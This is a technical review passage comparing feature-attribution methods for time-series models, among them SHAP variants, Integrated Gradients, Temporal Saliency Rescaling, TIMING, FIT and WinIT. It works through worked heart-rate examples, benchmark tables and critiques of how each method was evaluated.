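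Grouping is not always necessary. TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues, can score each reading separately on inputs of a few hundred readings. In one artificial task, the forecast depended on feature 0 around step 9 and on feature 4 around step 17. TempShap placed the two features' importance at steps 9.4 and 16.4 on average, and took half a second. GroupSegment-SHAP, which groups related features over stretches of time, placed it at steps 13.0 and 11.5 and took 64 seconds. Zhao and colleagues also report that WindowSHAP cannot separate the two features, but they tested a version in which each window covers all features. The original version by Nayebi and colleagues gives every feature its own windows, so it could have separated them.

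TempShap's scores are signed, and the signs affect its results in the deletion test. Zhao and colleagues compared it with PAX-TS, which alters inputs locally at several time scales. When they replaced deleted readings with averages, deleting by TempShap's ranking damaged the forecasts more than deleting by PAX-TS's ranking in 24 of 27 runs, but in only 14 when they ignored the signs. When they filled the gaps with predicted values, deleting by TempShap's ranking did more damage in only 3 of 27 runs, and the advantage disappeared, as in the comparison with one-at-a-time removal. TempShap is therefore good at locating the influential steps.

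### Segments that follow the data

LIME raises the same question of where to put the boundaries. For images, it switches off patches of similar pixels, which often correspond to objects, but a time series has no obvious equivalent. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, kept LIME's procedure for forecasting models and compared six ways of cutting the series:

- *Uniform* segments have equal lengths, and *exponential* segments grow longer towards the end.
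- Three methods use the matrix profile, which records how far each short stretch is from its closest match elsewhere in the series. The *slope* method cuts where that distance changes most sharply. The *bins-min* and *bins-max* methods join stretches with similar distances and differ in how they assign a step that could belong to two segments.
- *SAX* turns each value into a letter for its range, such as low, middle or high, and treats each run of the same letter as a segment.

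Schlegel and colleagues tested the scores by setting the top-scored readings to zero and dividing the rise in forecast error by the rise from changing random readings. A ratio above 1 is better than chance. Uniform segments worked well on air-quality inputs of 24 steps. On traffic inputs of 72 steps, the slope method reached 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one, compared with 0.55 and 0.62 for exponential segments. The slope method reached only 0.18 for a plain feed-forward network, which forecast much worse than the other two. They call these results preliminary and recommend uniform segments as a starting point.

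*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) adapts LIME to time series classifiers, starting from the question of what a meaningful representation of a time series would be. According to lecture notes from the University of Würzburg, the method first divides the series into homogeneous segments by detecting change points, where the series' behaviour shifts. The remaining steps follow LIME.

Data-driven boundaries can be worse than arbitrary ones. For the heart rates 80, 80, 120 and 118, SAX with three ranges gives low, low, high, high, so it cuts between hours 2 and 3. A change-point detector would very likely cut there too. If the model relies on the jump, this is the only boundary that splits the pattern, as in the second row of the table above. Both methods suit a model that responds to levels, such as a long period of high heart rate.

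### Groups built from learned shapes

*CoLaX* lets the groups follow characteristic shapes and takes account of the rest of the series. A heartbeat spike, for instance, may mean something different during exercise and at rest. It works as follows:

1. A separate network learns a dictionary of short shapes while it learns the classification task.
2. A summary of the whole series determines how much weight each shape gets in that series.
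3. Stretches that match a weighted shape strongly enough become the groups.
4. The model under explanation supplies their Shapley values, with linear interpolation across absent groups. Each reading receives the largest absolute score of any group that covers it.

CoLaX had the highest AUPRC on all four artificial datasets with known relevant readings. On one where identical shapes occur in different contexts, it scored 0.933, compared with 0.641 for ShapeX, an earlier method based on learned shapes, and 0.325 for Dynamask. Removing the part that summarises the series cut CoLaX's score to 0.290. On real electrocardiograms (ECGs), CoLaX's AUPRC was only slightly higher than ShapeX's (0.741 against 0.723), and its AUP (0.765 against 0.840) and AUR (0.674 against 0.696) were lower.

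These tests may overstate how well CoLaX explains a model. Because its network learns the classification task itself, it can find the stretches that determine the label even if the model under explanation uses others. Readings outside the selected stretches stay unchanged in every run, so they score zero. If a model relied on an artefact at the end of each recording, CoLaX would miss it unless its own network had also learned to use that artefact.

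### GRAIL and the effect of the replacement

Cardiologists divide a heartbeat into the P wave, when the upper chambers activate; the QRS spike, when the lower chambers activate; and the T wave, when the lower chambers recover. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses such intervals as groups and describes each with a few numbers, such as its level, trend and peak height. To remove one of these numbers, GRAIL draws a substitute from reference data and redraws the interval to fit. By default, it redraws the interval with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, which also takes into account the signal at the interval's edges. The scores are Owen values, a form of Shapley values that divides credit among intervals and then among the numbers that describe each interval.

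Age and sex can be scored in the same calculation as ECG regions. In a model that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, age had an average absolute score of 1.66 over 40 patients, compared with 1.54 for the highest-scoring ECG region and 0.24 for sex.

Menadjiev and colleagues argue that a fixed replacement, such as a flat line or noise, "frequently dominates the resulting explanation". The heart-rate table has an example, in which the replacement value alone reversed the sign of one group's score. Their main experiment removes each group and measures the rank correlation between its score and the model's response, first using regions redrawn by the generator and then using a spliced-in replacement that isn't meant to be realistic. The table gives their results for 30 artificial series and 100 heartbeats.

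| Method | Artificial, redrawn | Artificial, spliced | ECG, redrawn | ECG, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL, given the regions | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| GRAIL, finding its own regions | 0.774 | −0.086 | 0.496 | 0.191 |
| Dynamic WindowSHAP | −0.268 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.517 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |

On the artificial series, each method does well only under the kind of replacement it uses itself. This supports the argument that the choice of replacement can determine which readings seem important. But Menadjiev and colleagues found that their generator fitted these series worst, because it draws smooth curves and the background of the series is independent noise. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unrealistic replacement values.

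The heartbeat results support the argument much less. WindowSHAP and KernelSHAP used fixed replacements, yet their scores predicted the effect of redrawing a region fairly well, at 0.646 and 0.662. Region boundaries mattered more, as GRAIL fell from 0.828 to 0.496, below both other methods, when it kept the same generator but did not use the cardiologists' regions. In one comparison, GRAIL also took about 12 seconds per heartbeat, against 1.4 to 2.7 seconds for WindowSHAP.

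The main experiment changes the groups, the scoring method and the replacement together, so it cannot isolate the replacement. Three further tests come closer:

- Menadjiev and colleagues compared five sources for the substitute numbers. On heartbeats with given regions, the correlation under redrawing stayed between 0.669 and 0.696.
- On artificial series, they exchanged the Gaussian process for two neural generators. The correlation under splicing rose from −0.092 to 0.335 with one and 0.439 with the other, so the choice of generator changed the scores substantially. The second neural generator ran with an eighth of the sampled orders, which makes its figure less certain.
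- They trained a fast network to imitate the scores, once with spliced replacements and once with redrawn ones. Its correlation on artificial series was −0.183 and −0.195. The network failed in both cases, so the test cannot show whether the replacement matters.

None of these tests switches from a flat line or noise to the generator while keeping the regions and scoring method fixed, so they don't measure how often a fixed replacement dominates an explanation. GRAIL's experiments show that replacements can greatly change an explanation on some data, but not that this happens often.

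## Gradient saliency over time, its main failure and two repairs

SHAP and LIME use only the model's outputs, but they need thousands of model runs for each map. If the model is a neural network, the analyst can also compute its *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each reading changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the calculation used in training, gives this rate for every reading and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. KernelSHAP took 502,400 runs to map the same 1,488 readings.

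### The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient score of a reading is

R(t, i) = ∂f(X) / ∂x(t, i)

Many papers use the absolute value of the gradient. In the heart-rate example, where the model outputs hour 3 minus hour 2, the signed scores are 0, −1, 1 and 0. Computing them requires no replacement value, and only the two hours that the model uses have nonzero scores. But a patient whose heart rate never changed would get the same scores, because the gradient measures how sensitive the model is near a given input, not how much each reading contributed to the output.

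An input's gradient can be zero even when the output depends entirely on that input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A mortality model that is already almost certain of its prediction can behave in the same way.

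Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, averages the gradient over a path. Let X′ be a table of replacement values r(t, i). The score is

IG(t, i) = [x(t, i) − r(t, i)] × ∫₀¹ ∂f(X′ + α(X − X′)) / ∂x(t, i) dα

The analyst moves all readings together in a straight line from X′ to X, averages each reading's gradient along the path, and multiplies that average by how much the reading changed. In the example above, with a replacement value of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the reading changes by 2, so its score is 1. The scores always add up to f(X) − f(X′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the average with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

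Integrated Gradients scores also depend on the replacement value. For the heart rates, hours 2 and 3 get scores of −80 and 120 when the replacement is zero, and 19.5 and 20.5 when it is the series mean. These scores equal the Shapley values, as they do for any linear model. The two methods can differ when readings interact. If a model outputs the smaller of two readings, the readings are 1 and 3, and the replacement is 0, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1 because it stays the smaller along the whole path. Shapley values give each reading 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

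### Why early steps fade in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, a reading at step t reaches the final output only through every later update of the memory h. The chain rule turns this into a product:

∂f/∂x(t) = ∂f/∂h(T) × [∂h(T)/∂h(T−1) × … × ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t)] × ∂h(t)/∂x(t)

The bracket has T − t factors. If each one multiplies the signal by 0.9, a reading from hour 1 of 48 keeps 0.9 to the power 47, or 0.7%, of the weight it would have at hour 48. With factors of 0.99, it keeps 62%. Small differences in these factors between networks therefore produce very different maps.

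The LSTM, a common recurrent network, has *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that control what it stores, forgets and outputs. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) approximates each factor in the bracket as the output gate times the forget gate times a term for the flattening of the memory's output curve. All three are at most 1, so the product shrinks. This overstates the effect somewhat, because an LSTM has a long-term memory that passes directly from step to step, and along that route only the forget gates multiply. If a network has learned to keep its forget gates near 1, its gradient will fade slowly, so the amount of fading in a trained LSTM has to be measured.

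They tested it on artificial series of 100 steps and 100 features, made of random noise plus a block of informative readings, raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other. With the block in the first 30 steps, the LSTM's accuracy was 53.4%, close to guessing. A map that ignores those steps is then correct, because the model had not learned to use them. With the block between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy, so it must have used the block, yet its gradient map had an overlap score of 0.000. That score depends on the size of the map's values as well as their positions, so a map of tiny values everywhere would also score close to zero. But Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, repeated the experiment with precision and recall, which don't depend on the scale of the map, and found the same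 pattern, with both rising as the block moved later.

In the 2019 study, Ismail and colleagues found a similar result with brain scans. They trained an LSTM to recognise which task a person was performing, using scans of the task followed by a rest period. A model trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet of the tenth of readings that the LSTM's saliency map scored highest, more than 70% came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 points, while removing a tenth chosen from a modified network's map lowered it by 6, so the LSTM's own map had missed readings that it depended on.

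On the MIMIC-III task, *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) reports that gradient-based methods tend to highlight later observations and occlusion methods earlier ones. The gradient result is weaker evidence of a fault, since a patient's last few hours may well be the most informative.

Both Ismail papers propose remedies that change the model, so neither helps an analyst who has to explain one already in use. The 2019 remedy, input-cell attention, feeds the LSTM a weighted mixture of all inputs so far at every step, which gives the gradient a short route back to early readings. The 2021 remedy, saliency guided training, repeatedly replaces the readings that have the smallest gradients with random values and penalises the network if its output changes. After this training, the LSTM's gradients identified the block wherever it lay.

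### The 2020 benchmark

Fading affects recurrent networks, but the 2020 benchmark of Ismail and colleagues exposed a failure that occurs in other architectures too. They combined ten layouts of informative readings with seven kinds of background, from plain noise to wave-like and self-correlated series, to make 70 datasets. Each series has 50 steps and 50 features, or 2,500 readings. Some layouts have a large informative block in the middle (Middle Box) or in a different place in each series (Moving Box). In others, fewer than 5% of the readings are informative, concentrated in a few steps or a few features.

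They trained four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. They kept only models with an accuracy above 95%, so that a poor map could not be attributed to a model's failure to learn the task. They applied ten scoring methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, along with a random control. They replaced top-scored readings with samples from the process that had generated the background, which kept the altered series realistic.

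The methods usually found the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to almost every feature, informative or not, so recall across features was very high and precision very low. The model architecture affected the results more than the scoring method did. Removing the top-scored readings often reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random ones.

The 2021 paper reports results for a version with ten datasets. The table shows, for normally trained models, how far precision (AUP) and recall (AUR) exceed those of random scores.

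| Architecture | AUP, gradient | AUP, Integrated Gradients | AUR, gradient | AUR, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.083 | −0.017 | 0.062 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.075 | 0.185 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.233 | 0.125 | 0.191 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | 0.061 | 0.102 | 0.182 |

Precision differs by 0.32 between the best and worst architectures for Integrated Gradients, and by 0.18 between the best and worst of six gradient-based methods for the TCN. Architecture matters more, but Integrated Gradients still beats the plain gradient in all eight comparisons. The plain LSTM is less precise than random scoring with either method, as expected if its scores concentrate on late steps that hold only noise. Saliency guided training barely changed this for the plain gradient (−0.119), even though it had removed the bias towards late steps in the simpler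 experiment.

The benchmark can give an accurate map a low score, especially on recall. When the background is plain noise, the sign of the sum of just three informative readings gives the right class about 96% of the time. A model could therefore pass the 95% filter while ignoring most of a block of several hundred readings, and an accurate map of that model would have low recall. Low precision is more likely to be an error in the map, but a trained network may respond slightly to noise features, and a map that shows this is also accurate.

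### Treating the series as an image

To find out why methods that work on pictures fail here, Ismail and colleagues gave the same tables to an ordinary image network, which treats the 50 × 50 readings as pixels. Its gradient maps separated informative readings from the rest, while the TCN's maps highlighted whole time steps. They also gave a TCN 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, arranged in several shapes. The map was readable when the digit was a single feature over 784 steps, but much harder to read with two features over 392 steps or 28 features over 28 steps.

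Ismail and colleagues conclude that the maps break down when the network handles time and features together, but they leave the exact mechanism open. The architectures may explain part of it. A TCN, an LSTM and a typical transformer all begin by multiplying each time step's features by the same weight matrix W. In the simplest case, the gradient for step t is therefore Wᵀ × δ(t), where δ(t) is a short vector that depends on how much the rest of the network responds to that step. If δ(t) becomes 100 times larger, so do the scores of all 50 features at that step, including noise features whose weights are small but not zero. An image network also slides a small filter along the feature axis, so distant features at the same step don't share a multiplier in this way.

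Ismail and colleagues warn that using image networks for time series often lowers accuracy and makes the input much larger.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Since the maps were better at finding steps than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. *Temporal Saliency Rescaling* (TSR) works on top of any existing scoring method:

1. Compute the ordinary map R(X).
2. For each time step, set all its readings to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the step's *time-relevance score*.
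3. In each step whose score exceeds a threshold α, set one feature at a time to zero, recompute the map and add up the changes again. This gives the *feature-relevance score*.
4. Multiply the two scores. Readings in the skipped steps score zero.

A noise reading may have a high gradient only because it shares a time step with an important one. Removing the noise reading should then leave most of the map unchanged, so its feature score stays low.

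For the four heart rates, Integrated Gradients with a zero replacement gives 0, −80, 120 and 0. Setting hour 2 to zero changes the map by 80, and setting hour 3 to zero changes it by 120. With only one feature, steps 2 and 3 give the same numbers, so the final scores are 0, 6,400, 14,400 and 0. TSR loses the signs and increases the contrast, because hour 2's score is now 0.44 times the size of hour 3's instead of 0.67 times. With the plain gradient, TSR would return zero for every hour, because the gradient of a linear model is the same for all inputs and masking never changes the map.

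In step 3 of the printed algorithm, the formula sets X̄(i, :) to zero, which in the paper's notation masks feature i at all time steps, but the comment beside it and the text refer to masking feature i at time t. Suppose lactate is relevant only at hour 10 and heart rate only at hour 40. If the analyst masks whole features, both features and both hours get high scores, so the product of the feature and hour scores is also high for lactate at hour 40 and heart rate at hour 10. Masking single readings avoids this. The paper's estimate of the computation required fits only the single-reading version, and its supplement presents whole-feature masking as a separate variant that needs less computation. The formula is therefore very probably a misprint, but anyone who implements it literally gets a cruder method.

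Ismail and colleagues give results for the TCN on two layouts, using their score-weighted versions of the measures.

| Method | Middle Box: AUPRC | AUP | AUR | Moving Box: AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| TSR with gradient | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

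TSR raises the plain gradient's AUPRC by 0.068 on Middle Box and 0.110 on Moving Box. It beats DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values that uses the network's internal structure, by about 0.05 on both. However, the resulting maps still assign most of the credit to the wrong readings. In the full-size versions of these layouts, more than 35% of the readings are informative, so random scores would have roughly that precision. TSR also made the maps visibly clearer for most scoring methods, though not for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

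TSR takes a lot of computation because every masking requires a new map. For T steps and d features, the paper estimates T + T × (1 − α) × d maps, treating α as the share of steps that TSR skips. On a MIMIC-III table with 48 steps and 31 features, that is 1,536 maps with no skipping and about 718 with α = 0.55. With 50-point Integrated Gradients, 718 maps take about 35,900 gradient calculations. The variant that masks whole features needs only 79 maps.

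Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, measured this running time on current networks. TSR with Integrated Gradients and α = 0.55 took between 176 and 1,002 minutes on four networks, and they did not run it on a fifth, which uses a language model. Their method, WinTSR, took 1.9 to 6.3 minutes on the same four. It keeps the two scores and the multiplication but measures the change in the model's output rather than in a saliency map, so each masking takes only one run of the model.

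In Islam and Fox's tests, which combine removing the top-scored readings with keeping only those, TSR ranked fourth of eleven methods on electricity data, third on traffic data and fifth on MIMIC-III. Plain Integrated Gradients ranked sixth, fourth and eighth. Simple one-at-a-time ablation, a form of occlusion, ranked second on all three with a small fraction of TSR's computation. The MIMIC-III results are hard to interpret. Islam and Fox conclude that TSR's top readings matter but are not sufficient for the prediction, based on reported falls in AUC of 0.79 to 0.95. But the four networks started with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.82, so these figures can't be plain falls in AUC.

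Yeo and colleagues more recently tested TSR on five clinical models and six combinations of dataset and task, using the version of their deletion test that fills in the patient's nearest value. TSR beat plain Integrated Gradients on all five models, but by only 0.003 on two of them (0.063 against 0.060, and 0.054 against 0.051). Its largest lead was 0.013 (0.062 against 0.049). TSR therefore appears to help consistently, though the gain on clinical records is much smaller than the visual improvement on artificial blocks would suggest.

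### TIMING

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) modifies the path of Integrated Gradients instead of rescaling its results, because a zero replacement shrinks the whole series at once. Halfway along the path, the heart rates 80, 80, 120 and 118 become 40, 40, 60 and 59. The jump is smaller, but hour 3 is still 1.5 times hour 2, as it is all along the path. The path never includes a series in which one part has changed and the rest hasn't, so the method can't measure the effect of breaking a relation between hours. The shrunken series may also be off-distribution.

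TIMING therefore holds some readings at their original values while the others shrink. If it holds hours 3 and 4, the halfway point is 40, 40, 120 and 118. The efficient version works as follows:

1. Choose points along the path from zero to the full series, as in Integrated Gradients.
2. At each point, scale the whole table, then draw n random segments. Each covers one feature over a random stretch of consecutive hours. Restore the original values in those segments.
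3. Compute the gradient, and discard it for the restored readings.
4. For each reading, average the gradients from the points at which it was not restored, and multiply the average by the reading's value.

By default, n is 50 and the segments last 10 to 48 hours. On a MIMIC-III table with 32 features, that leaves roughly 60% of the readings at their original values at any one point on the path. TIMING draws a new set of segments at each point instead of repeating the whole path for every set, so it takes about as long as plain Integrated Gradients, around 0.04 seconds per patient.

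The table shows how this affects the scores for two readings, assuming the replacement value is zero and TIMING holds the other reading fixed half the time.

| Model and readings | Output | Integrated Gradients | TIMING | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2, with 2 and 3 | 6 | 3, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 | 6, 6 |
| x1 + x2, capped at 1, with 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

TIMING would reproduce occlusion with zero exactly if it always held every other reading fixed, and it would be Integrated Gradients if it held none fixed. As it holds more readings fixed, it gives more credit to readings that affect the output only together and less to readings that can substitute for each other, like the two high heart rates in the alarm example.

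The table also shows that TIMING lacks completeness. Its scores add up to 9 in the first row and 0.5 in the second, although the output changes by 6 and 1. Integrated Gradients computes all scores along one path from a single starting table, so they add up to the change in output. TIMING averages each reading's score over many starting tables, which differ from reading to reading, so the scores are not shares of a common total. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum can differ from the change in output and accept this in exchange for testing more contexts. With TIMING, a doctor could no longer read a lactate score of 0.1 as ten percentage points of predicted risk.

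Holding segments may not make the inputs more realistic either. As Jang and colleagues argue, the table at each point is closer to the patient's real record, but the borders between held and shrunken stretches create jumps the patient never had. In the example, the rise from hour 2 to hour 3 grows from 40 beats to 80. TIMING also leaves the recurrent network's chain of factors in place, so it does not address fading.

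The ablation on MIMIC-III compares three versions by removing the 50 top-scored readings one at a time and adding up the changes in the prediction.

| Method | Removed readings set to zero | Removed readings set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.172 |
| Single readings held at random | 0.350 to 0.354 | 0.174 to 0.175 |
| TIMING (segments held) | 0.366 | 0.177 |

The gain over Integrated Gradients is small, 7% with zeros and 3% with averages. About half of the 7% comes from holding readings at all, and the other half from holding them in segments. The standard error over five repetitions is 0.021 with zeros, about as large as the gain, and 0.011 with averages, about twice the gain. The scores of all versions may have risen and fallen together across the repetitions, which would make the ordering more reliable than these errors imply, but Jang and colleagues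 do not report the paired differences that would show this. The removal rule affects the scores much more than the method does, since using averages instead of zeros halves every score in the table.

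## FIT and WinIT, which score readings by the shift they cause in the prediction

FIT (Feature Importance in Time) and its successor WinIT score each reading by how far it shifts the prediction. Both were built for models that give an output at every step. SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods instead explain the prediction itself, such as why a patient's predicted risk is 0.8. If the risk was 0.3 an hour earlier, a doctor may care more about what made it rise. A blood test that has been abnormal for two days can account for much of the 0.8 but none of the increase.

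### FIT's definition

At step t the model receives one new reading for each feature, and its prediction moves. To compute a FIT score, Tonekaboni and colleagues reveal one of the new readings, fill in the others with plausible values, and measure how close the prediction comes to its new value:

score(i, t) = KL(p(t) ‖ p(t−1)) − KL(p(t) ‖ p(t, only i))

Here p(t) is the prediction from all readings up to step t, p(t−1) is the prediction one step earlier, and p(t, only i) is the prediction from the past plus reading i. The first term is the total shift, and the second is the part of that shift that reading i does not explain.

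KL divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. It is 0 when they agree, and it grows when the stand-in gives a low probability to something the reference set treats as likely. For a yes-or-no outcome,

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the risk rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the total shift is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.534. The table shows the scores of four new readings.

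| Only reading revealed | Risk with that reading | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.508 |
| Blood pressure | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.341 |
| Temperature | 0.3 | 0.534 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.2 | 0.832 | −0.298 |

Lactate alone nearly reproduces the new prediction, so it scores close to the maximum of 0.534. Oxygen saturation alone would have moved the risk away from 0.8, so its score is negative. But the sign doesn't show whether a reading raises or lowers the risk. If the risk had fallen from 0.8 to 0.3, and lactate alone had taken it to 0.4, lactate would still score +0.561.

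FIT tries each reading alone, so its scores don't necessarily add up to the total shift. The scores for lactate and blood pressure sum to 0.849, which is more than the total. Two readings that move the prediction only in combination can both score about zero. The analyst can avoid this by revealing a group of readings at once, such as heart rate and blood pressure, but has to choose the groups.

### The generator that fills in unseen readings

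FIT fills in the unseen readings with a *generator*, a second neural network that learns to forecast the next step's readings from the past ones. It trains on the same series as the model but needs no labels. Its forecast is a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which gives an expected value for each feature and describes how the features vary together. For each reading, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the series up to step t, and again on the series up to step t − 1.
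2. Use the generator to forecast the readings at step t.
3. Fix reading i at its actual value and adjust the forecast for the others. If systolic blood pressure is lower than expected, the expected mean blood pressure falls too.
4. Draw the unseen readings several times, run the model on each completed series, and average the outputs.
5. Compute the two divergences and subtract.

Step 3 makes this a form of conditional removal, so it can assign importance to a reading that the model doesn't use. The scores also depend heavily on the quality of the forecasts. When Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced the generator with the previous value of each feature, FIT's AUROC on artificial data fell from 0.72 to 0.53, close to chance. It fell to 0.48 when they filled in averages instead.

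A good generator can cause a different problem by giving positive scores to features the model ignores. Temperature scores 0 in the table only because filling in every other reading returned the old risk of 0.3. Suppose instead that lactate has been climbing and the generator forecasts a further rise, so that the filled-in series give an average risk of 0.5. Every feature the model ignores would then score 0.534 − 0.193 = 0.341 at that hour. This may be one reason why FIT tends to mark many features in the same hour as important on the MIMIC-III task, as Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023) observed in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*.

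### FIT's own experiments

Tonekaboni and colleagues used three artificial datasets, including the State data. In the Spike data, a label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of three features and stays at 1, which makes that spike the only relevant reading. The Switch-Feature data resemble the State data but have three hidden states and features that vary smoothly over time. The table compares FIT with Integrated Gradients and with a form of occlusion that replaces readings with values of the same feature from elsewhere in the dataset.

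| Method | Spike AUPRC | State AUROC | State AUPRC | Switch-Feature AUROC | Switch-Feature AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.798 | 0.171 | 0.720 | 0.159 |
| Occlusion | 0.932 | 0.554 | 0.025 | 0.590 | 0.048 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.671 | 0.565 | 0.041 | 0.545 | 0.045 |

Occlusion did better than FIT on the simple Spike data, but FIT was far ahead on the other two datasets. There, gradient methods found the right feature but kept highlighting it for as long as the state lasted. This counts as an error because the answer key marks only the moment of change. The result shows that FIT is better at finding moments of change, but the other maps may still describe the model accurately.

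In the deletion test on the State data, removing FIT's top-scored readings lowered the model's AUC by 0.71, to at most 0.29, which is much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test replaced each removed reading with the previous measurement, so the network probably kept predicting the old state after the state changed, and the drop overstates how much information the readings held.

On the MIMIC-III mortality task, removing each patient's 50 top-scored readings lowered the AUC by 0.133 (±0.025) with FIT, 0.095 (±0.042) with occlusion using random values, and 0.056 with Integrated Gradients. These uncertainties are large, and the test used only patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply, the cases for which FIT was designed. Removing the top 5% of scores instead produced similar drops with FIT (0.046) and DeepLIFT (0.045), a gradient-based method. On a second task, predicting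 treatments such as ventilation, removing 50 readings produced a smaller drop with FIT (0.050) than with GradSHAP (0.072), a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. FIT's advantage on clinical data was therefore limited to patients with large changes in predicted mortality risk.

### WinIT and readings that act later

FIT scores a reading only at the step when it arrives. Suppose lactate spikes at hour 10 but the model's predicted risk jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 only at hour 12. At hour 10 the prediction does not change, so lactate scores 0. By hour 12 the spike is among the past readings, so the model outputs 0.8 whichever new reading the analyst reveals. Every feature at hour 12 therefore scores 0.534, including those the model never uses.

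WinIT, the method of Leung and colleagues, also looks at later predictions. For one feature, let E(a, b) be the change in the prediction at step b when the feature's values from step a to step b are hidden and a generator fills them in. The importance of the reading at step a for the prediction at step b is

I(a, b) = E(a, b) − E(a + 1, b)

and when a = b it is simply E(b, b). The subtraction is necessary because hiding hour 10 alone changes little if lactate stays high, as with the two high heart rates in the alarm example. WinIT therefore hides everything from hour 10 onwards, then subtracts the effect of hiding only the later hours.

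| Lactate hidden | Risk at hour 12 | E | Importance of the first hidden hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 10 to 12 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Hours 11 and 12 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Hour 12 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The three scores add up to 0.50, the effect of hiding all three hours. The same holds for any window, because the intermediate terms cancel. (The table uses the change in risk. WinIT's formula adds up the changes for both outcomes, which doubles every number.)

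WinIT gives each reading one score by averaging the reading's importance over N predictions, starting with the one at the reading's own step. With N = 3, the hour-10 reading scores (0 + 0 + 0.45)/3 = 0.15.

WinIT credits the reading that first carried the information, which may not be the one the model uses. If lactate rises at hour 10 and stays high, a good generator given the hour-10 value will fill in high values for hours 11 and 12. Hour 10 then gets most of the credit, even if the model uses only the latest lactate reading.

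### WinIT against FIT and Dynamask

Leung and colleagues added a Delayed Spike dataset, in which the label changes two steps after the spike. They compared WinIT, using a window of 10 steps, with FIT and Dynamask, which learns a mask over the input. The first three columns give AUPRC, and the last gives the fall in AUC after removing each patient's 50 top-scored readings.

| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike | State | MIMIC-III |
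|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 | 0.099 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.073 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.082 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

The delay reduced FIT's AUPRC to almost nothing, and the true spike ranked 168th on average among 240 readings. WinIT was barely affected.

Dynamask's scores on artificial data are less reliable because it gives many readings the same score. When a single relevant reading ties for first place with many others, the standard calculation draws a straight line from a precision of 1 to a precision near 0, and the area under that line is about 0.5. Dynamask scored almost exactly that on both spike datasets. Without the straight-line step, its AUPRC on the State data fell from 0.278 to 0.038, while WinIT's stayed at 0.260 and FIT's fell to 0.194.

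On MIMIC-III, the test replaced a top-scored reading and all later readings of the same feature. Replacing a reading at hour 1 changed 48 values, while replacing one at hour 48 changed only one. Leung and colleagues note that this favours methods that flag early readings, so they tried two other rules. One stopped replacing values once the feature had moved by more than one standard deviation, and the other also fixed the total number of replaced values. WinIT stayed ahead under both, although the order of the other methods changed. Its lead over Dynamask was smaller when measured by average change in prediction (0.079 against 0.076) than by AUC.

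The analyst has to choose the window size, N. On the Delayed Spike data, performance improved as the window grew to N = 3, just enough to cover the delay, and then levelled off. On MIMIC-III, many window sizes gave similar results.

### Limits of both methods

WinIT's generator is simpler than FIT's in that it forecasts a feature from past readings only, without adjusting for the other features' current values. As a result, it could fill in a systolic pressure of 130 beside an actual mean pressure of 50, an off-distribution input. FIT's generator avoids this by adjusting for the revealed reading, but it forecasts only one step ahead.

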